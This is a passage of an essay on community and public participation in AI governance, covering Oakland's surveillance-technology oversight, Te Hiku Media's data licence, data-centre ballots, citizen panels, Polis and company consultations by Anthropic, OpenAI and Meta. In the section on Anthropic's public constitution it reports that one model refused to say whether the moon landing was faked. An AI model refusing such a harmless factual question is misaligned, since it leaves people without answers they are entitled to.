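5. **Annual review.** The agency reports on the past year, the commission gives its opinion, and the council considers whether the city should keep using the technology.

The first step sets the kind of clear starting point that Kaiser's agreement with its unions lacks.

The impact report must describe the alternatives the agency considered, including those that involve no new technology, and explain why each was inadequate. It must also cover the costs, the likely effects on civil liberties, and what went wrong when other governments used the product. If the hospital with the ranking tool had to write such a report, its managers would have to explain in public why they were not hiring two more nurses. The obvious weakness is that the agency writing the report wants the technology. A commission with its own expertise can catch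 some omissions, but it has only 90 days and relies on the agency for much of its information.

The annual review addresses how to remove a system that is already running, which a simple veto does not. Each year the police must report how often they shared data and with whom, along with complaints, breaches, costs and any evidence that the technology works. The commission then considers whether the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and whether civil liberties are safe, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026). In July 2026 the council's agenda included a decision on whether to keep using several police technologies, and residents used it to object to licence-plate readers, according to comments on the City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology* page.

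### Oakland's vote on Flock cameras

A police proposal in late 2025 was a difficult test of the Oakland commission's influence. The police wanted a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety for 290 cameras that record the number plates of passing vehicles. The contract would also give them 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, and let them connect privately owned security cameras to the same network.

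In October the commission voted 4–2 against the proposal over privacy concerns. On 18 November the council's public safety committee split 2–2. Another committee then sent an amended proposal straight to the full council, though many people had expected it to return to the public safety committee, according to Piedmont Exedra. On 16 December, after 145 members of the public spoke, the council approved the contract 7–1.

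Supporters of the cameras had a serious case. Oakland had 509 police officers, while a study for the city had recommended 877. The police credited the cameras with 98 arrests and the recovery of 32 vehicles and 29 guns since July 2024, but these figures can't show how many of the crimes the police would have solved without the cameras. A police lieutenant also linked the cameras to a fall in homicides and carjackings, but offered no comparison that would separate their effect from other causes.

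The council rejected the commission's advice but changed the terms. Two councillors added stronger limits on sharing data outside California and a plan for five independent audits during the contract. One of them, Rowena Brown, had voted against the proposal in committee but later voted for it. The commission's objections probably helped win these changes, although the tied committee vote and months of public protest also put pressure on the council.

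Later events gave the commission's supporters more reason to worry. In November 2025 a police spokesman said the department had always prevented agencies outside California from seeing its Flock data, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). But a regional law-enforcement centre inside California had access and had let a third organisation search the data on its behalf. The centre made 374 searches in about a year, 226 of them related to the federal agency that investigates firearms and explosives. The police concluded that some searches had broken state law, and they cut off the centre's access that November. They explained this to the commission in July 2026, according to minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026).

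If councillors didn't know about these searches in December, they approved the safeguards without hearing about an important way around them. The episode also supports the case for oversight, because an internal audit found the problem and the police acted on it. The commission asked for more information in the next annual report, which the council can consider when it decides whether to keep the cameras.

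Elected officials can also be more cautious than their advisers. In August 2026 the council of Oxford, Ohio, voted 6–1 to end its Flock contract, although its police review commission had recommended keeping the cameras with more safeguards. One safeguard would have reduced the number of police departments that could see Oxford's data, then 2,215, according to WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026). Councillors said residents' concerns had persuaded them. Mountain View, California, ended its contract after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to see its data without the local police knowing, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025).

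In each city, the elected council could refuse a system. Residents who disliked the council's decision could lobby it or vote its members out, but they could not veto the system themselves. They still had far more influence than a public register of algorithms gives them, since a register only lets them learn that a system exists.

### Refusing the data

A community can also try to control AI by controlling the data that developers need. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, holds decades of recordings of Māori speakers. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build software that transcribes te reo Māori, the Māori language.

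Such data is valuable because there is so little of it. Te Hiku did not want outside companies to use the data to build products and sell them back to Māori, so it wrote its own licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku acts as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and can allow projects that benefit Māori and refuse others. Its position is unusually strong because it also built the software and does not depend on a vendor that might withdraw.

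A licence gives someone permission to use material on certain conditions. If a university accepts Te Hiku's terms and then passes the recordings to an advertising company, Te Hiku can end the permission and may be able to sue. It can also keep the recordings on its own servers and decline to hand them over, which is probably its best protection because it works without a court.

But the licence does not bind a company that finds Māori speech somewhere else. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-recognition model it released in 2022, on audio from the internet that included Māori. Members of Te Hiku's team objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission. A developer may argue that copyright law allows it to copy public recordings for training, and courts in different countries may rule differently on this. Even when a developer has clearly broken a licence, the community has to discover the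 breach and pay for a lawsuit. By then the developer may already have trained its model, and removing the influence of particular recordings is difficult.

The law is also uncertain, because copyright usually belongs to individuals or companies, and a language belongs to neither. The OECD essay notes that the legal status of community ownership of data is unclear in most countries, and it recommends studying New Zealand's work on Māori data. It also distinguishes a trust, in which trustees decide on a community's behalf, from a commons, in which the community decides for itself. A guardian such as Te Hiku has to make many decisions for the speakers, who therefore depend on how well it represents them.

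This approach suits a small language better than a large one. If every English-language radio station in New Zealand refused to share its archive, developers could still get plenty of English recordings elsewhere.

### Voting on data centres

Communities have used binding votes most often against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. People who oppose a data centre near their homes often worry about electricity bills, water and noise.

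Residents can vote on data centres because a data centre needs land, and American local governments have long controlled land use. A developer may need the town to rezone a field, grant a building permit or supply water. An AI model needs none of these from the towns where people use it.

This also limits what a vote can achieve. A town that rejects a data centre may still have AI cameras on its streets, and its hospital can rank patients with a model that runs in another state. Approving a data centre doesn't give the town a say over what the computers do. The owner often rents them to other companies and may know little about how they are used. A resident who fears losing her job to AI can vote against the building, but that will do little to save her job if the developer finds another site.

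Some communities prefer to negotiate a community benefit agreement, a contract in which a developer promises benefits to local groups if they support the project or at least do not oppose it. In an early and influential example from 2001, the developers of an entertainment district beside the Staples Center in Los Angeles promised a coalition of local groups jobs for residents, affordable housing and money for parks. A data-centre developer might agree to limit noise at night, use recycled water and pay for new power lines so that households do not have to.

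The groups have the most bargaining power before the town grants its permits, because the developer can't build without them and delay costs money. Once the building is up, the groups have only the contract, so it needs to be specific. A promise to "support local employment" is almost impossible to enforce, but a promise to hire 40 residents by a certain date, with a payment for each job not filled, gives a court specific terms to enforce. The agreement should also bind anyone who later buys the site. If the town writes the same terms into its own agreement with the developer, the town can sue to enforce them and residents won't have to pay for the lawsuit.

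Critics see some of these agreements as a way to buy consent cheaply. The developer can choose which groups to negotiate with, and those groups may live far from the noise and ask for something like a new sports field, which does not help someone who can hear cooling fans from her bedroom. Supporters reply that a town that refuses gets nothing and may still share a river or electricity grid with a data centre in the next county. Both arguments are reasonable, and which is stronger depends largely on whether the people nearest the site took part in the negotiations.

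### When a refusal affects other people

A data centre's noise affects one town, but people across the country may benefit from the AI it runs. The town's voters have little reason to consider those benefits. If voters in every town ignore them, developers may build too few data centres, or build them where residents have the least power to object. Similarly, a city that refuses licence-plate readers may make it harder for neighbouring cities to find stolen cars.

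Cambridge's rules hindered research. The biologist David Baltimore complained that the city prohibited work the NIH would have allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Until Harvard finished its laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT or as far away as New York. Scheffler also describes how Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared delays, took important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological-warfare laboratory. The local rules had moved some of the risk to other people.

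Over time, the rules seem to have done less damage than their critics feared and may have helped the city. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, an executive preferred Cambridge partly because "the battle […] has been fought", while nearby towns were still uncertain. A rival, the Genetics Institute, had tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting about the plan, the city considered banning the research, and the company gave up. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's strict ordinance made the city friendly to business and helped keep the industry there. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city.

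The ordinance doesn't fully explain Cambridge's appeal to biotechnology companies. Biogen's scientists wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and would probably have considered Cambridge under many different rules. Some Californian companies chose places with lighter regulation, and in 1982 the New York Times attributed the industry's fast early growth in California partly to this. The history supports the narrower conclusion that companies can tolerate strict local rules if the rules are clear and unlikely to change.

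Companies want stability, which conflicts with a community's wish to be able to change its mind. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but objected to a full permit review every year, because the city could then have closed a plant that had cost millions of dollars. Biogen got an annual inspection instead. An annual vote makes more sense for Oakland's cameras, since a city can end a software contract at much lower cost. For a data centre, residents may do better to insist on strict conditions and penalties before construction than to keep a right to close it later.

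One answer to the wider problem is to let a higher level of government overrule a town when the benefits to everyone else are large. American states can usually do this. This gives people outside the town a say, but it also lets a company that has lost a local vote lobby the state government. The developer can also offer the town more. If a data centre is worth a great deal to the rest of the country, its owner should be able to afford quieter fans and lower electricity bills for the neighbours. Such offers work less well when people object to a harm that money cannot easily repair, such as the use of camera data to find and deport them.

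Community approval doesn't necessarily protect those people either, because a majority can accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority. Some opponents of Oakland's cameras feared that federal agencies would use them against immigrants, many of whom cannot vote. But Tuan Ngo, an immigrant from Vietnam, spoke in favour of the cameras because he wanted them to protect immigrants' businesses from robbers. The council heard from 145 people who chose to come, and could not tell from them what most immigrants in Oakland wanted.

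## Asking randomly selected members of the public

Oakland's council could have learned more about immigrants' views by inviting residents at random, including people who would never come to a public meeting. Citizen panels use this approach. They bring together members of the public, chosen by lot to resemble the population, to study a question and make recommendations.

Supporters think panels especially suit general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which many organisations adapt to many uses. One model may summarise a nurse's notes, mark a pupil's essay and draft a landlord's eviction letter. The nurse may have a union, but the pupil and the tenant probably have nobody to speak for them. Organised groups put their own members first, so a union and an association of software companies could agree on a rule that suits them both but ignores the tenant. A random sample of a few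 hundred people would include tenants roughly in proportion to their numbers, and no organisation would have chosen any of the members.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions about AI that affect the whole of society. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* also summarises the moral argument that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss it and to understand the reasons for it.

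### The Danish consensus conferences

Citizen panels on technology largely began in Denmark. In the mid-1980s its government created the Danish Board of Technology to assess how new technologies would affect society, according to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation. In 1987 the board developed its own version of the consensus conference, which was already used in American medicine, and gave lay people the central role.

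The panel controlled much of the process. The citizens set the agenda, according to *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* (Andersen and Jæger, 1999). They also helped choose the experts who would answer their questions. After hearing the experts, the panel wrote its conclusions and read them out to the experts, the public and the press. The experts could correct factual errors but not change the panel's opinions, according to the board's own description, which the Co-Intelligence Institute reproduces. The report then went to members of Parliament.

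In 1992 a panel on the genetic manipulation of animals decided that engineering new pets would be "entirely unacceptable" but that using the same methods to develop a cancer treatment would be ethical. The Context Institute reports that these conclusions influenced later legislation. The panel judged two uses of one technology separately, which would not have been possible in a vote for or against genetic engineering.

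Britain tried the method in 1994, nine years before its much larger public debate on genetically modified crops. The 16 members of its panel on plant biotechnology included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*.

Danish panels tried to find wording that every member could accept. This gives politicians a clear message, but members who are tired or outnumbered may agree to a sentence they do not believe. Horst and Irwin argue in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge* that consensus is more than the absence of disagreement and reflects a particular political outlook. A country with a less consensual tradition might get less from the same method. The Danish government dissolved the board in 2011, after it held more than 20 conferences.

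### How a citizen panel works

Suppose a health ministry wants the public's advice on whether hospitals should use tools that rank patients by urgency. It might send invitations to 10,000 random addresses and get 500 acceptances. Older and better-educated people would probably be over-represented among the 500, so the organisers would use stratified selection. They would sort the volunteers by characteristics such as age, sex, education and region, then draw names by lot within each category until the panel matched the population. If 30 per cent of adults were over 60, a panel of 50 would have 15 members over 60.

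Stratified selection corrects only for the characteristics the organisers count. If people who distrust hospitals throw the invitation away, a panel with the right number of 60-year-olds will still have too few sceptics. Paying members and covering their expenses brings in some people who would otherwise refuse.

The panel then needs a briefing that gives the best arguments on each side. An outside committee that includes people from both sides should check it, because a briefing can mislead by leaving something out, such as the option of hiring more nurses. Panel members discuss the briefing in small groups, where a facilitator stops confident speakers from taking over, and each group agrees on questions to ask experts.

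Organisers find out what members think at the end in two main ways. In a consensus conference or a citizens' assembly, members write their own recommendations. In a deliberative poll, they rate a fixed list of proposals before and after the discussions, and the organisers compare them with a control group that only fills in the surveys. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which developed the method, has held more than 150 such polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). Members of a deliberative poll answer in private and don't have to agree with one another, but they can't support a proposal that isn't on the list, such as more nurses if the ministry lists only versions of the ranking tool.

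Finally, the ministry replies to each recommendation, giving reasons, by a date it promised in advance. The process is still consultation unless a law makes the result binding, and a politician can break the promise. *AI and Democratic Publics* cites French President Emmanuel Macron's efforts as evidence that selection by lot has failed in practice. Macron had said he would pass on the proposals of a citizens' climate convention "without filter", but he weakened or dropped many of them.

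### How Polis finds agreement

Small groups are expensive, and a few dozen people can't raise every concern. Polis, an online tool begun in 2012, lets thousands of people take part. Each person sees other participants' short statements one at a time, votes to agree, disagree or pass, and can add new statements. In *Polis* (2021), the tool's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, report that the Taiwanese government's vTaiwan process used it to discuss how to regulate Uber and Airbnb.

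The software records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone has not seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It then places everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into two to five opinion groups.

For each statement, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

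(agree votes in the group + 1) ÷ (all votes in the group + 2)

The count of all votes includes passes. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme result. If one person has voted and agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1, and if nobody has voted, it is 1/2. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together to get a score for "group-aware consensus". Here are three invented statements that everyone in two groups of 100 people has voted on.

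| Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Estimates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 81/102 and 21/102 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 50 | 51/102 and 51/102 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 60 | 61/102 and 61/102 | 0.36 |

In the first two rows, 100 of the 200 people agree with each statement, but the second statement scores higher because its support is spread evenly between the groups. Multiplication also makes a group's size almost irrelevant. If all 990 members of one group agree with a statement and all 10 members of another reject it, the score is only about 0.08.

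This method protects minorities better than a simple majority vote, but only minorities who vote alike. Deaf participants who disagree about most subjects may end up in different groups, where a statement can score well even if all of them reject it. The method also favours statements that hardly anyone could oppose, such as a call for AI to be honest. Such statements help to find common ground but don't help much with a hard choice. Because each extra group multiplies the score by another number below 1, scores from different discussions are not comparable. A statement with 60 per cent support in each of five groups scores about 0.08.

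### Anthropic's public constitution

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on public deliberation, according to *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024). In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project and used Polis to let Americans write rules for a chatbot.

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. An AI model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then makes such answers more likely. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing constitution from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when members of the public supplied the principles instead.

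A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region. The company could not match them by race because its tools did not record race. The researchers also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. This made the exercise easier to run, but it left out people whom AI may affect even though they know little about it.

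The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start the discussion and cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant. One statement they removed was "The AI should report illegal activity", because changing a constitution would not give the model a way to report crimes. This was a reasonable technical decision, but the public might also want to discuss whether a company should build a chatbot that reports its users.

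The researchers then took the statements with the highest Polis scores until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The objection is only partly right. Voters fell into two opinion groups, and each score was the estimated support in one group multiplied by the estimated support in the other, so every principle had estimated support of more than 72 per cent in both. Either group could therefore have blocked a principle, but a minority scattered across the two groups could not.

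About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible, and included a principle that answers should be "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social characteristics in a standard test of stereotypes, and the two models did equally well in language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. None of the tests directly measured how closely either model followed its constitution.

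In March 2024, Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It did not replace its own constitution with the public's. The researchers chose the question, and participants voted without discussing the statements with one another. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce more considered views.

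### OpenAI's thousand reviewers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare public opinion with the company's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, to judge examples rather than write principles. They had to be able to read English, and OpenAI did not select them at random.

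Each person reviewed five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the requests, concentrating on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion. It then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

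The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. OpenAI notes that another model might have interpreted the Model Spec differently, and that the one it used had already learned from data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. It did not show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that they would have recognised their own views in them.

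OpenAI had a fair reason not to follow the rankings automatically. One political message written by a chatbot for one voter may seem harmless, but a company has to consider what would happen if a campaign ordered a million of them. Participants could not weigh that danger because they judged each answer separately. A citizen panel could have read about mass persuasion, questioned experts and then decided whether to allow the message. OpenAI says future studies need to give people more context and time. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes collective alignment as one of OpenAI's investments in public feedback.

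### Meta's community forums

Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, has come closest to holding real citizen panels. It runs its "community forums" as deliberative polls with the Stanford lab. In October 2023, participants spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about chatbots, including whether chatbots should remember past conversations and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. An advisory committee checked the briefing, and software managed the small video discussions and prompted people who had not spoken. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

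| Forum | Participants | Main question | Changes that Meta reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | What principles should guide how chatbots treat users? | Notices to users, rules on chatbot memory, a more neutral default style |
| October 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How personal and proactive should AI agents be? | None named |
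| November 2025, with five other companies | 503 people in India and the United States | How should people use AI agents? | None named |

The 2023 participants may not have been as highly representative as Chang and colleagues say. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people who had already signed up to answer its surveys. About 5,500 were interested in the forum, nearly 4,000 received an invitation and 1,545 took part. About 60 per cent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum, whereas the Pew Research Center had reported only five months earlier that few Americans had tried ChatGPT. YouGov adjusted the results for characteristics such as age, gender and education, but that would not fully correct for an unusual interest in chatbots.

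During the weekend, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, for example from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain and from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States. Participants also became more likely to agree that chatbots repeat biases in their training data, by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States. The two changes together fit better with people learning about the subject than with the briefing simply having promoted Meta's products.

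Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with guiding the company's notices to users and informing its approach to chatbot memory. Participants strongly supported letting chatbots use past conversations, provided users knew about it. They also helped persuade Meta's designers to give AI agents a more neutral style by default. These are real product decisions, but only Meta knows whether it would have made them without the forum. If it already wanted chatbots to remember their users, it gave up nothing by following the participants' advice on memory.

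After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab promised to call participants from every past forum to tell them what had happened (*Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, lists participants' preferences but does not name a product that changed as a result.

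Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the 2025 forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive, low-risk work but wary of using them for medical or financial matters. They became more open to riskier uses if the user had to approve the final step, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. The lab announced another forum for 2026 with more companies, but no results appeared to be public by early December.

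Meta set the agenda for its participants, whereas members of a Danish panel set their own. Meta selects subjects that are important, difficult and broad enough to affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". Answers to broad questions stay useful as products change, but the rule also makes a forum unlikely to consider whether Meta should launch a particular product.

### Rules for a model and the decision to release it

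Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all asked the public how AI should behave, but none asked whether to release a particular model, how much testing it needed first or when to withdraw it. The two kinds of question can overlap, since a ban on romantic chatbots would be both a rule of behaviour and a term of use. But a panel asked only to write rules for a chatbot's behaviour has no way to recommend against releasing it.

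Huang and colleagues did not seek public input on decisions about how a company is organised or governed. They warn that their method could do harm if it distracted people from those decisions or if someone presented it as suitable for making them.

Companies have reasons to decide for themselves whether to release a model. They may have to act within weeks, and the evidence may include security flaws that would be dangerous to publish. A panel could avoid much of these problems by setting conditions in advance. It might recommend, for example, that no company release a model that gives useful help with making a biological weapon. Specialists could then test for this. A company would not have to call the panel back for each launch, but someone outside the company would have to check that it had met the conditions.

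Panels can also advise lawmakers, who can bind every company at once. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about a Colorado law on algorithms that make or influence important decisions. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that build and use it, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. These topics are much closer to deployment decisions than a chatbot's default style is.

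A government can also ask a panel a yes-or-no question. In 2017 South Korea paused construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked 471 citizens whether to finish them. They studied the question for about a month, then 59.5 per cent said yes and the government resumed construction. The government was not legally bound by the result but had promised to respect it, so the panel had far more influence than any of the companies' participants.

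A month is a long time for an AI company, and simulating a panel with AI agents would be much faster. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), by researchers at two South Korean universities, tested this partly by creating agents from the profiles of participants in the Shin-Kori poll. The agents did not reproduce the real panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. In other experiments with simulated citizens, agents changed their positions about as much when they could not see one another's arguments, so discussion probably did not cause the changes. The researchers suggest using such agents to bring out arguments and perspectives. A health ministry could use them to look for gaps in its briefing on the ranking tool, but it would still need to invite real members of the public.

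## The case against stakeholder participation

Consulting the public, or even one ward of nurses, costs money and takes people's time, and some critics think it often does more harm than good. Some object that organisations give participants too little power and therefore exploit them. Others think participants should not make these decisions, because elected institutions or the managers responsible would make better ones.

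### Free work and borrowed consent

Suppose the company that sells the ranking tool invites eight nurses to a two-hour workshop. They explain that the alerts interrupt their medication rounds and that the tool misreads a common abbreviation. The company fixes both faults and sells the improved tool to forty other hospitals. The nurses' own hospital announces that nurses helped design it. When another nurse there later says the ranking is unsafe, her manager replies that nurses were already consulted.

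The eight nurses have improved a commercial product without pay. Consulting them also let the hospital claim their support, which makes it harder for their colleagues to object. Some critics therefore consider participation-washing worse than no participation.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues argue in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that AI companies already depend on a great deal of unpaid participation. Drivers who use Google Maps supply the data behind its traffic predictions, and people label images when they pick out pictures to prove they are human. Many don't know they are doing useful work. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative to people who refuse, and pay those who agree.

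They also think consultation fits badly with how software companies make money. A company profits by selling one product in many places at little extra cost, but the eight nurses know only their own hospital, and another may use the same abbreviation for something else. Holding a workshop at each of the forty hospitals would use up much of the saving, so the company has a reason to consult only once.

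Long before AI, people in power used participation to make it seem that others had consented to their decisions. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, point out that Britain ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs in the 1920s, which made colonial orders look as if they had local support. They also quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "participate" as "I participate, you participate, we participate" and ends with "they profit". Six of the seven researchers gave Google or DeepMind as their employer, so this criticism also comes from inside the industry.

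Participants who control a project may still lose control of its results. Birhane and colleagues describe a community of more than 400 people in over 20 countries who worked on machine translation for African languages. Members voted on meeting agendas, chose their own roles and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. But a company with more data and computing power could use their work to build products and keep the profits. Te Hiku Media avoided this with its Māori recordings by refusing to share them freely, which also limits what well-meaning outsiders can do with them.

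### How much power participants get

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues studied 80 papers about AI projects that used participatory methods and recorded what stakeholders could influence in each project.

| What stakeholders could do | Projects |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 of 80 |
| Help set the system's scope and purpose | 8 of 80 |
| Influence the model, such as the factors it considers | 8 of 80 |
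| Take part throughout the project | 3 of 80 |
| Reject AI as the solution | 0 of 80 |

In 74 of the projects, the people in charge chose who took part. One of the 12 researchers and practitioners Delgado and colleagues interviewed admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing.

These figures support the charge that participants rarely have much power, but the zero in the last row may be an undercount. If stakeholders reject an AI system at the first meeting, researchers have no system to write about, so a review of papers on AI design will miss the case. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, lists stakeholder feedback among the possible reasons, including both feedback the organisation requested and protests. The OECD essay's figure of 80 initiatives also appears to come from Delgado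 and colleagues, so the two sources should count as one piece of evidence.

Companies seem to have done no better. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They concluded that participation gave the public no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies. Staff said they usually consulted subject experts rather than the public. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

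Twelve interviews are too few to describe an industry. However, the researchers looked for people who knew about participation, and even those interviewees could describe few examples. The interviews also took place before Anthropic's public constitution, OpenAI's thousand reviewers and Meta's forum on chatbots. Those projects involved far more people, but the companies still kept the final decision.

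Newer counts do not clearly show whether participants have gained power since then. Communities led 39 of the 131 projects in Mushkani's 2026 catalogue, and only 6 were public consultations. The catalogue cannot show how common it is for people to influence decisions, although its figures look much better than Delgado's, because Mushkani left out projects in which people had no documented way to do so. Only three of the projects he included counted as "co-governance".

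Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 37 studies of tools similar to the hospital's. Doctors took part in nearly all of them, nurses frequently and other staff only occasionally. The reviewers had planned to grade how much participation each study allowed, but dropped the idea because the studies either did not report it or left too much to interpretation. If published studies rarely report how much power participants had, the word "participatory" in a title is weak evidence that they had much.

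### Is weak participation worse than none?

The interviewee who defended two-hour workshops has a point. The nurses' advice about the abbreviation could prevent a mistake, which would benefit patients at all forty hospitals even though the nurses had no vote. If the realistic alternative is a tool that no nurse has seen, nurses who refuse to take part uphold their principles but leave their patients somewhat worse off.

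Participants without formal power can also make a decision look less legitimate. Oakland's privacy commission publicly opposed the police cameras, so nobody could claim it had approved them. The eight nurses would be in a similar position if they could publish their own account of the workshop, including any doubts about the ranking. A confidentiality agreement would prevent this, and fear of a manager might too.

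The harm therefore depends heavily on terms that an organisation can change while still making the decision itself, such as pay and the right to publish dissent. Having someone else run the process may also help. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed a 2023 programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence generative AI. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

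This reply is weaker against the complaint about scale, because paying eight nurses fairly does not make their knowledge apply to forty hospitals. It also does not address projects that are harmful as a whole. Birhane and colleagues warn that participants may improve a dataset that someone later uses to target refugees. Those participants would have done better to refuse, but they would have needed to know how their work would be used.

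### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) disagree with him in *Beyond Participatory AI*, but set out the main steps of his argument.

1. Participation costs money and time and can lead to worse-informed decisions, so its supporters must show that it is worth the cost.
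2. The cost can be justified when a power coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or involves them in a system of cooperation. In those cases people can demand that the power be democratically legitimate.
3. AI creates no new coercion. If a court uses software to decide who stays in jail before trial, the coercion comes from the court.
4. AI has no pervasive effects of its own, because these come from the social structures around it. Nor does it create or extend systems of cooperation.
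5. The demand for participation in decisions about AI therefore rests on weak grounds.

Himmelreich also argues that stakeholder participation would overlap with existing institutions. Courts, police forces and public hospitals already answer to laws and elected governments, so a separate public process for their software would partly repeat work that other bodies have the authority to do.

He also argues that participation can add to injustice, because it takes a lot of resources and people with money and free time can usually spare more of them. *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (Lin, 2024) explains, in discussing Himmelreich's argument, that majority rule can also shut out the marginalised people whose treatment prompted the demand for participation. Suppose the ranking tool works badly for patients who speak through an interpreter. If the hospital asks all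 its patients to vote on the tool, most won't have this problem and may approve it.

Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the executive and administrative parts of government. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also prefers indirect democratic oversight, because direct participation could be expensive, inefficient and a heavy burden on citizens. Birhane and colleagues want participation to grow but partly agree, writing that participation organised by private companies cannot replace democratic politics.

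Maas and Moreno Inglés stretch the word "coercion" a long way when they argue that AI coerces people. Their reason is that people cannot opt out of AI because hospitals, banks and courts have built it into their work. People cannot easily opt out of electricity either, but few demand a vote on the software that controls each power station.

Their reply about pervasive effects is better. They argue that developers build values into a system, so its effects do not come only from the society around it. For example, the ranking tool's designers might define urgency as the risk of dying within 24 hours. A patient in terrible pain who is likely to survive would then move down the list. Someone at the vendor made that choice, and the hospital's managers and the health minister may not know about it.

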